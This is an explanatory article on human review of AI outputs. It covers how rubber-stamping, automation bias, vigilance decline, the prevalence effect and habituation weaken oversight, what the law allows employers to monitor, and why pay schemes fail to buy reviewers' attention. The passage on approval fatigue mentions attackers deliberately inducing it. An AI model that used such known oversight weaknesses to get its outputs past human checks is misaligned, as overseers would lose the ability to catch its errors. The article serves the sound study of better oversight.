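# Human review and approval of AI outputs when reviewer attention cannot be observed

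## What an approval is supposed to show, and why attention cannot be recorded

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. Radiologists check AI readings of scans, recruiters check AI rankings of applicants, and programmers check AI-written code. The reviewer can approve, correct or reject the output. Lawmakers and companies rely on this step as a safeguard, sometimes as the last one. But an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the output.

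Suppose two claims handlers at an insurance company, Anna and Ben, each receive 100 decisions drafted by an AI system, and three decisions in each batch are wrong. Anna reads every file and rejects the three wrong ones. Ben rejects three at random without reading any, because he suspects that approving all 100 would look odd. His method lets all three errors through about nine times in ten. The company's log shows 97 approvals and three rejections for each of them, with names and times. The two records differ only in which three decisions were rejected, and a manager would have to know the right answers to see that the difference matters.

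Ben is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them enough to find an error. He and Anna differ in engagement, the attention and effort a reviewer actually gives to a case, which nobody else can see directly.

### The arithmetic of a review

The AI error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, q, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. A wrong output that passes review is an escaped error, and the expected rate of escaped errors is p(1 − q).

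The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how Anna and Ben each review 1,000 outputs, with p at 3%. Anna is now more realistic, finding 80% of the errors and raising a few false alarms. A third column shows a reviewer who approves everything.

| Of 1,000 outputs, 30 of them wrong | Anna reads | Ben rejects 30 at random | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 24 | 1 | 0 |
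| Wrong outputs approved (escaped errors) | 6 | 29 | 30 |
| Correct outputs rejected (false alarms) | 6 | 29 | 0 |
| Correct outputs approved | 964 | 941 | 970 |
| Total approved | 970 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate, q | 80% | 3% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 0.6% | 3% | 0% |
| Escaped errors as a share of all outputs, p(1 − q) | 0.6% | 2.9% | 3% |

Before review, an output has a 3% chance of being wrong. If Anna approves it, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If Ben approves it, the chance is still 3%, so a customer learns nothing about whether a decision is correct from Ben's approval. Ben also does harm by holding up 29 correct decisions.

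Without further work, the company can see only the override rate, which is the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. It equals pq + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, q is the share of errors the reviewer finds, and f is the false alarm rate. The company doesn't know p, q or f, so very different situations can produce the same override rate. If an AI system is wrong 5 times in 1,000 and the reviewer finds 90% of the errors and raises no false alarms, the reviewer rejects 4.5 outputs per 1,000 on average and misses 0.5 errors. If the system is wrong 50 times in 1,000 and the reviewer finds 9% of the errors, again with no false alarms, the reviewer still rejects 4.5 outputs but misses 45.5 errors. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good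 or the review may be ceremonial, and that an organisation should not confuse the two.

### Four claims behind one click

People who rely on an approval, such as a patient, a regulator or the reviewer's own manager, usually take it as proof of four things:

- The reviewer was able to judge the output.
- The reviewer had enough time and the right information.
- The reviewer had the authority to refuse.
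- The reviewer did examine this case.

An approval is supposed to show that the reviewer had the ability, working conditions and authority to review the case, and that they examined it. Only the examination is engagement. An organisation can document the other three before any case arrives, with training records, staffing plans and access rights, but the reviewer may or may not examine each new file they open.

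Research on human oversight has made the most progress on the conditions that make a good review possible. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set out earlier. Reviewers need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system and of the consequences of intervening, and the causal power to change the outcome. They also need self-control, which fatigue can impair, and fitting intentions, meaning the motivation to do the job properly. Poor working conditions can reduce both motivation and attention.

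*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides review into steps. Cues that something is wrong must be available to the reviewer, who must detect them and interpret them correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible. Engagement matters most at the detection step, when the evidence of an error is on the screen and the reviewer has to notice it. The paper attributes failures at this step to lapses of attention and motivation, but also to bad interfaces, poor training and too little time. A low catch rate is therefore weak evidence of laziness, since Anna might read every word and still miss an error that the software displays badly or that she never learned to recognise.

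Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. Such a reviewer lacks the necessary ability, conditions or authority, which an organisation can provide with money and better rules. A reviewer who has all three can still stop examining the outputs because of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even against other evidence) or habituation (the weakening of scrutiny after many uneventful cases).

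### Much of the reading happens outside the tool

Software can log when a reviewer opens a case, scrolls and clicks "approve", but much of the work happens outside the review tool. A doctor may have examined the patient that morning, a lawyer may print the contract and read it on a train, and a programmer may run the new code on another machine. Each might then spend five seconds in the tool after half an hour of careful checking. A case may also stay open on the screen while the reviewer is at lunch. Time logs therefore measure use of the tool rather than attention, though they still have some value as evidence.

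An employer could try to measure a reviewer's attention with a webcam, an eye tracker or software that analyses typing. In Europe, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and general data protection law restrict such monitoring.

### What the law lets an employer watch

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. How far it restricts the monitoring of reviewers depends on whether attention counts as an emotion. The fullest official answer is in the non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect.

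Under the guidelines, "emotion" has a broad meaning, but the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. Such data includes facial expressions, voice, typing patterns, eye movements, heartbeats and brain signals, but not written text. The ban would therefore cover an AI system that judged Anna's mood from her typing rhythm, but not one that judged it from the comments she writes on claims.

The European Commission's guidelines follow a recital of the Act in treating fatigue as a physical state, like pain, so a system that detects a tired pilot or driver to prevent accidents does not infer an emotion. Attention is harder to classify, and the guidelines address it only through examples. A university may use eye-tracking software to follow where students look during an online exam, because the software infers no emotion, but it may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students'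 interest and attention. An employer may not use AI devices to measure boredom among employees unless a lack of concentration would pose a specific danger, as with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess anyone's work performance.

By analogy, an eye tracker that only logged which parts of a document a reviewer looked at would seem to fall outside the ban, but software that turned the same gaze data into an attention score probably would not. The Commission limits the safety exception to protecting life and health and expressly excludes property and fraud, so an insurer or a bank could hardly invoke it. A hospital would have a better argument, but it would have to ask whether a less intrusive method would work, such as planting known errors in the queue and counting how many its doctors find. Even if it qualified, it would still face the rule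 against using the data to judge performance, and it would be collecting the data to judge how well its doctors review.

The line is also hard to draw in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis of the ban, points out that a system can mistake expressions of pain or fatigue for emotions, so telling them apart would require examining more than biometric data in each case. Monitoring that falls outside the ban must still comply with data protection law, which already restricted such systems before the AI Act. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices and required a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position.

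The leading European dispute over plain timing data, which involves no biometrics, concerns warehouse work. Amazon France Logistique computed performance indicators from every scan its workers made with handheld scanners, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million in December 2023. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that it held unlawful. One, named "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The other two recorded scanner downtime of ten minutes or more and interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify every pause. It also found it excessive to keep all the data and indicators for 31 days, when weekly totals for each employee would have been enough for planning, appraisal and training.

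Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled part of the decision and cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on European court rulings, reports that the court found all the disputed indicators compatible with the company's legitimate interests and with workers' rights, but upheld the finding on the 31-day storage. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives more of the court's reasoning. The speed indicator was used to find handling errors, did not set the pace of work, and covered only one of four tasks. The downtime indicator ignored pauses shorter than ten minutes. The court understood the remaining indicator to cover only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

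The speed indicator is much like a flag for approvals that come too quickly to be genuine. After the appeal, a French employer has a reasonable case for such a flag if it is narrow and used to find errors. Storing every reviewer's timings in detail is riskier. Amazon lost on that point because it could not show that purposes such as planning work and evaluating staff required keeping each indicator for the full 31 days. An auditor who wants to reconstruct last quarter's reviews would need much older records. Proving that reviews took place might be a better reason for keeping them, but the court did not have to decide that.

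### Looking without noticing

If the law allowed all of this and Anna agreed to wear an eye tracker, the recording would show where her eyes went. A well-known experiment with radiologists suggests that we could infer little about her attention from that.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, gave 24 radiologists the familiar task of finding nodules in lung CT scans. Each radiologist examined five scans, which averaged ten nodules each. The researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. According to National Geographic, the gorilla faded in over three consecutive images and out over the next two. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it.

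The radiologists had not rushed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, reports that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images containing the gorilla, and that eye tracking confirmed 12 of those who missed it had looked directly at it. *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, from the Association for Psychological Science, adds that they scrolled past it more than four times on average. All of them saw it when the researchers showed them the image again afterwards, so it was easy to see for anyone who knew to look. Drew also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla.

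A gaze log would have shown that those 12 radiologists looked at the target. Anyone who treated the log as proof of a proper examination would have been right that the radiologists were working but wrong about what they noticed. They were concentrating on nodules, and people absorbed in one task often miss something obvious that they did not expect, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The experiment shows that people can look at something without noticing it, but not that the radiologists were careless.

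The 83% may not reflect the rate of clinical error, because a gorilla is not a medical finding and a specialist may be right to ignore what does not matter. Other studies have used more realistic objects. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such research, found five papers on radiology, and some of the unexpected objects in them were clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that spotting one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice others. If the same holds for text, a reviewer who corrects one mistake in an AI-written report may be more likely to miss the next one, even though the correction would look like good evidence of care.

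Gaze data would be more useful for detecting that a reviewer skipped a page than for confirming that she took it in. If Anna's eyes never reached page four of a document that exists only on her screen, she did not read that page. But she could also look at a page without taking it in.

### Inferring engagement from other evidence

Anyone who wants to know whether a review was genuine must therefore infer it from results, traces or tests. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by its results, as a reduction in the frequency and severity of harm. For many decisions the results come late, and for some they never come. A company, for example, rarely learns that an applicant it turned down would have done the job well. Traces such as review times, edits and written reasons exist for every case, but Ben could produce most of them without reading. Kasneci and Kasneci propose tracking average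 review time, override rates and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. The planted errors test what Anna can find, or what she usually finds if the test resembles her ordinary work.

Evidence about one particular claim is much harder to get. When Anna rejects a wrong decision and gives the right reason, she almost proves that she examined that file, but none of her 97 approvals provides comparable evidence.

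## How reviewers stop checking

Anna may read every file in her first week and approve most of them after a glance by the end of the year, without deciding to neglect her work. Psychologists have identified four processes that can cause this change. Her attention can fade during a long session, she can overlook errors because they are rare, she can follow the AI system's suggestion against her own evidence, and she can get used to approving. The four often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others. A rest break helps a tired reviewer, for example, but she may still overlook errors because they are rare.

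### Attention fades during a long session

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators tended to miss faint signals on long watches. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. At irregular intervals the pointer made a double jump, and they had to press a key. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the later ones.

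Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. One explanation is that monotonous work leaves people under-stimulated. Another is that watching for a rare signal is hard work that drains mental resources faster than people can restore them. Either way, the participants could still see a double jump, but their attention had declined.

Anna's work differs from the clock test in ways that should help her. She sets her own pace, she can go back a page, and an error stays in the file until she finds it, whereas a double jump is over in a second. So the size of Mackworth's effect may not carry over to reading documents, but the effect is still a good reason to compare the errors a reviewer finds early in a session with those she finds late.

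### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a well-rested reviewer can miss errors because errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered images, a task loosely modelled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

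When people search for something that is nearly always absent, they learn to give up sooner, because "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer. They also demand stronger evidence before they answer "yes", so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets.

The effect makes a reviewer less useful as the AI system gets better. Suppose Anna misses errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers, and an upgrade cuts the AI error rate, p, from 10% to 1%. Her catch rate, q, would fall from 84% to 70%. Escaped errors, p(1 − q), would fall from 1.6% of outputs to 0.3%, so customers would be better off, but a tenfold reduction in AI errors would reduce escaped errors only about fivefold. An employer who had measured her catch rate before the upgrade would overestimate it afterwards. The exact figures come from a simple visual task, which differs from reading an insurance decision, but the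 reason for giving up early seems likely to apply to both.

### Following the machine's suggestion

Unlike Mackworth's and Wolfe's participants, a reviewer of AI outputs starts from a machine's answer, which makes automation bias possible. She may accept a wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this bias with anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an answer they saw before forming their own. They add that overloaded people fall back on rules of thumb.

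Explaining an AI system's recommendation can make reviewers more likely to follow it without improving their decisions, although many designers hope that reviewers will use the explanation to find flaws. In a field experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition for health innovations (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). The evaluators worked without AI, with a bare recommendation to pass or reject the entry, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI advice were 19% more likely to side with the AI system's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. The rationales increased compliance further, but the decisions were no better than with bare recommendations.

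An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that the advice came from GPT-4, an older language model, and that 72 of the evaluators were experts. On objective criteria, which concern checkable facts, the rationales made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed explained advice 12 percentage points more often than unexplained advice, and the experts were as susceptible as everyone else. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more when the AI system recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it. Closer reading may have led them to disagree, or they may have already disagreed and looked for more evidence.

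Following advice more often is fine if the advice is good, and in the 2025 results both groups with AI advice made better decisions than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper, which found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. With explanations, evaluators rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and they made fewer of what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice. Correctness was judged by agreement with the panel, since nobody yet knows which of the innovations will succeed.

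Both versions of the result count against using explanations as proof of oversight. A language model writes its rationale the same way it writes its recommendation, by producing plausible text, so the rationale may not reflect how the model arrived at the recommendation. An evaluator who reads the rationale carefully has examined an argument for the answer but may not have checked the entry itself. Medicine may face the same problem. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

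### Getting used to approving

Automation bias can affect the first case a reviewer sees, whereas habituation develops over repeated approvals. Each time an approval causes no trouble, the reviewer learns that they could have skipped the check. A night's sleep restores their attention but doesn't undo what they have learned.

Companies that build AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, call this problem approval fatigue. Their products often ask the user for permission before acting. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users who are used to the prompts approve actions without scrutiny. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

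The largest body of evidence on how reviewers change with experience comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Someone who wants to change a program there submits a pull request, which a reviewer can approve, request changes to or only comment on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews submitted over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI coding agents. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, by how much experience the reviewer had at the time, from least to most.

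| Measure | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code: approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | first and tenth decile |
| AI-written code: changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% | first and tenth decile |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | first and tenth decile |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | first and tenth decile |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | each reviewer's first and second half |
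| Human-written code: approved | 37.8% | 29.1% | January and June |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, while inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. 52% of the reviewers approved more in the second half of their reviews than in the first, 28% approved less, and the rest stayed the same. Approval averaged 30.1% over the first half and 36.8% over the second.

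Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code in the same projects. Approval of that code fell over the same months, so reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about everything. In January they approved AI-written code less often than human-written code, but by June they approved it about 10 percentage points more often. This comparison is rougher than the rest of the study because it uses monthly averages instead of following individuals. Programmers may also have given AI agents their easier tasks and kept the hard ones, which would lower the approval rate for human-written code.

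### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust, they may have had too much to review, or they may have become habituated.

Workload is the explanation with the least support. Reviewers took more than three times as long to respond, which suggests a growing backlog, but that time runs from submission to review, and most of it may have passed before the reviewer opened the code. If pressure were pushing people to approve, those whose response times grew most should also have become the most lenient. Yu and colleagues found almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.08, which could easily be chance). They did not directly measure how much other work each reviewer had.

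Habituation fits the data better. It predicts that reviewers will approve more and comment less as their own experience grows. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that justified trust would have led reviewers to approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

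The decline in comments is weaker evidence than it seems that reviewers have stopped looking, because even the most careful reviewer finds less to comment on in better code. A reviewer who has good reason to expect sound code also has good reason to spend less time on it.

The typical pull request in the study did not get shorter, so reviewers were probably not approving more because the changes had become simpler. Yu and colleagues also estimated how much each reviewer's approval depended on experience and how much on the calendar date. Experience mattered and the date hardly did, which seems to count against the idea that software updates had improved the agents. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

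Reviewers could also get better code as they gain experience. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers who keep refining the standing instructions they give their agents. If the GitHub reviewers did the same, the code they received would have improved over time, and their growing trust would have been justified.

Yu and colleagues did not measure how many faults the code contained, so we cannot tell whether trust or habit explains the drop in change requests. In an invented example, reviewers request changes only when the code is faulty, 14% of pull requests are faulty at first, and reviewers catch 80% of those. They therefore request changes on 11.2% of pull requests, as in the first decile. The later figure of 5.6% could mean that only 7% of pull requests are now faulty and reviewers still catch 80% of them, so escaped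 errors have fallen from 2.8% of pull requests to 1.4%. It could equally mean that 14% are still faulty and reviewers catch only 40% of them, so escaped errors have tripled to 8.4%.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that people treat AI-written code differently as they gain experience with it, but it does not show whether they let more errors through.

### What reviewers say they do

Interviews suggest that reviewers sometimes reduce their checking deliberately. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 12 regular users of AI when they had accepted its work without checking properly. One described examining the system's work at first and then relaxing: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew they were not checking properly and called it a problem of discipline. But a third said they might not notice when busy,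 and several recognised a lapse only after something went wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist.

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 were experienced programmers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most rarely watched an agent while it was running and relied on reviewing the finished code. Some were strict about this, and one said they read and approved every single line. Others described shortcuts:

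- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's own summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary ways of coping with more material than anyone can read. That is fair, but each shortcut can let errors through. The last is the most worrying, because it leads people to do the least checking on subjects they know little about. One developer who had only just learned the language Go shipped a feature written in it and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." In terms of the review steps that Gaube and colleagues set out, this developer was attentive but perhaps unable to interpret the cues.

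Dissanayake and colleagues then tested the shortcut of relying on passing tests. Thirty-six people each completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and the researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence in the 43 cases where they failed, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

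In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but often their extra checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

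The experiment also suggests that scrutiny can fade quickly. In another third of the tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make them less careful again. However, only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the result justifies little more than running a larger experiment.

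### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies. An organisation can enforce breaks, divide long jobs into shifts, move people between tasks, group related actions into one review, and let agents take minor actions without approval. It can also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI so that they keep the skill to judge it. One argument for breaks and rotation is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. However, this is a position paper that draws its ideas from earlier research on automation and doesn't test any of them on people who oversee AI agents.

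Breaks are the remedy with the oldest evidence. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in performance. His result concerns fatigue within a session, and there is little reason to expect breaks to undo a habit that took months to form.

The most common proposal is to send the reviewer fewer requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. The evidence comes from a computer model, not a study of people. In the model, a program decides which of 125 possible coding-agent actions need human approval, and a simulated reviewer judges them perfectly up to a set number of cases. Each further case lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With the limit set at 25 cases, sending 64% of the actions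 for approval let 42% of the dangerous ones through, and sending all of them let 57% through.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers, and the three "reviewers" whose risk judgments the paper compares were language models playing roles. The model helps explain how extra requests could backfire, but employers should not use it to decide how many cases a person can safely review.

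Users already reduce approval requests themselves. The *Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users more often let agents proceed without asking, but also interrupted them more often, than other users. They may have moved their attention from routine permissions to moments that seemed to need it. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether they catch as many errors this way.

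The choice of which requests to remove matters as much as the number removed. Suppose again that 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that Anna catches 60% of the errors when she reviews everything, so 12 escape. A filter now sends her only the 200 most suspicious outputs, which include 24 of the errors. The other six escape without review, so she must catch at least 18 of the 24, or 75%, to do as well as before. She now reads a fifth as many outputs, and errors make up 12% of her queue instead of 3%, so the prevalence effect should also be weaker.

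Under escalation by stakes, the organisation sends a person the outputs that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as large payments or irreversible deletions. Amazon's service for building agents has a version of this, with a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a second route for cases where a person must change the details or add context. This saves attention for the decisions that matter most. But high-stakes outputs are not necessarily more likely to be wrong, so errors in Anna's queue may be as rare as before, and she may still miss them because they are rare. Automatic checks that correct errors before she sees them make the remaining errors rarer, so she may miss those too.

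Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that no one person reviews too large a share of the AI-written code, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. They did not test either measure. Their data suggest that moving a reviewer from one AI tool to another would achieve little. Among people who had reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex, although the samples were small. Rotating reviewers to work without AI seems more promising, but it would mean using reviewers who know each project less well.

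Some experimental evidence suggests that telling reviewers about their mistakes helps them fix more defects. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Participants got better at recognising defects but did not carry out extra checks more often. No comparison group went without the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from learning that the tasks contained traps. Participants' confidence hardly changed after they saw what they had missed.

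## Why paying for correct results does not buy attention

Suppose Anna never tires, has formed no bad habits and trusts the AI system exactly as much as it deserves. She may still skip checking its outputs, because checking takes effort and nobody can see whether she does it. Several economic models suggest that paying her for correct decisions works badly when the AI system is accurate, and worse as the system improves.

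### The employer sees results, not effort

Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard. In a survey of contract theory, Duetting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) describe it as the risk that people will act against their employer's interests unless they have a suitable contract. The usual remedy is to tie pay to something the employer can observe, as a sales commission does.

That remedy works only if results depend on effort. Before AI, a claims handler who decided cases without opening the files would get many of them wrong, and the mistakes would eventually expose the handler. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 3% of the time, so a handler who approves every draft without reading anything is right 97% of the time. Anna is right 99.4% of the time, leaving false alarms aside. A company that paid per correct decision would pay her only about 2.5% more than that handler.

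A better AI system raises the chance of success for a worker who makes no effort, so the employer has to offer more to make effort worthwhile. The economists Colliard and Zhao call this a free-riding effect.

Some field evidence suggests that effort does fall. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help, and found that recruiters with better AI put in less effort and assessed the résumés less accurately. Automation bias could also explain this, so the experiment doesn't prove that the recruiters were weighing effort against reward.

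### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, analyzed how free-riding affects wages and named the result the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep a reviewer vigilant rises sharply, even though there are fewer errors to find.

A rational company might then give up on careful review even where a person and an AI system would do best together. In an article on the research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three alternatives. The company could delay adopting the AI system, rely on the system alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans had similarly concluded in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an employer who wants human effort is likely to invest less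 in making the AI reliable.

### What a reward per correct output costs

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives the clearest version of the mathematics. In its model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Effort costs the reviewer c(e) and catches a fraction q(e) of the AI's errors. If the AI errs with probability p, the final output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer can see whether outputs are correct but not e.

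In a simple case, the share of errors Anna finds is q(e) = e, and her effort costs her c(e) = e²/2 dollars per draft. She finds half of the errors at half effort, which costs her 12.5 cents, and all of them at full effort, which costs her 50 cents.

Now the company pays her a reward R for each correct draft. Her expected income per draft is R(1 − p(1 − e)), which rises by pR for each extra unit of effort. Her cost of effort rises at the rate e. She raises her effort until the two rates are equal, so e = pR. To hold her effort at 0.5, the company must set R at 0.5/p.

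| AI error rate, p | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward R per correct draft | $5 | $50 | $500 |
| Expected pay per draft | $4.75 | $49.75 | $499.75 |
| AI errors Anna corrects per 1,000 drafts | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Pay per corrected error | $95 | $9,950 | $999,500 |

Anna works equally hard in all three columns, and her effort costs her 12.5 cents a draft. Nearly all the money the company pays her is for drafts that the AI system got right by itself. Inspecting only a random tenth of the drafts wouldn't lower her average pay, because the company would have to offer ten times as much for each correct draft it inspected.

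Buying a worse AI system would be a mistake in this example. If p is 10% and Anna checks at half effort, 5% of the drafts go out wrong, compared with 1% if p is 1% and nobody checks.

### The impossibility theorems

Yin and colleagues prove two general results. The first assumes linear pay, which rises by a fixed amount for each correct output, and a reviewer who doesn't mind risk. Expected pay must then be at least C/p to sustain a given level of effort, where C is a constant that depends on that level. The example above is a special case of this result.

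The company could instead pay only above some threshold, hold a lottery among accurate reviewers, or reward Anna for agreeing with a colleague. The second theorem covers all of these schemes, provided that pay depends only on which final outputs are correct, plus chance, and never falls when more of them are correct. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, expected pay must then be at least a constant times log(1/p). This minimum has no upper limit as p approaches zero, though it grows much more slowly than 1/p. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples.

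Both theorems assume that pay can't be negative, which economists call limited liability. Without that rule, the company could keep Anna's effort at 0.5 very cheaply. At p = 0.1%, it could pay her a flat 37.5 cents per draft and fine her $500 for each error that escapes. Extra effort would save her as much in fines as it previously earned her in rewards, so she would choose the same effort. Her expected fines would be 25 cents per draft, leaving 12.5 cents, which exactly covers her effort. But a single fine would wipe out her pay for more than 1,300 drafts, so few people would take the job or be able to pay the fine.

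The second theorem is also limited, because it applies only to a single pay rule that must sustain effort at every value of p. An employer who knows p can do better by changing the rule as the AI system improves. At p = 1%, for instance, the company could offer Anna a prize of about $82 for each error-free batch of 100 drafts. She would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would win the prize about 61% of the time, so the expected cost would be about 50 cents per draft instead of $49.75. If p then fell to 0.1%, keeping her effort at 0.5 would cost about $5 per draft unless the company moved to batches of 1,000. The company would also have to find out whether every draft in a batch was right before awarding the prize, and this is roughly the work it hired Anna to do.

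The theorems don't cover a bonus for each real AI error that Anna corrects, either, because that pay depends on the AI system's draft as well as the final output. In the example, a bonus of 0.5/p per correction keeps her effort at 0.5 and costs an expected 25 cents per draft, whatever p is, and the company needs to verify only the drafts she changed. This seems much better than paying for accuracy. But at p = 0.1% she would earn $500 about once in 2,000 drafts, and most people would value such a rare bonus at less than its expected value. The company would also need to know p and raise the bonus every time the AI system improved.

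### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose giving the reviewer some errors whose frequency the employer controls. Before each draft reaches Anna, there is a probability ρ that the company replaces it with one it knows is wrong. The company pays her a bonus b for each planted error she corrects and nothing for correcting real errors.

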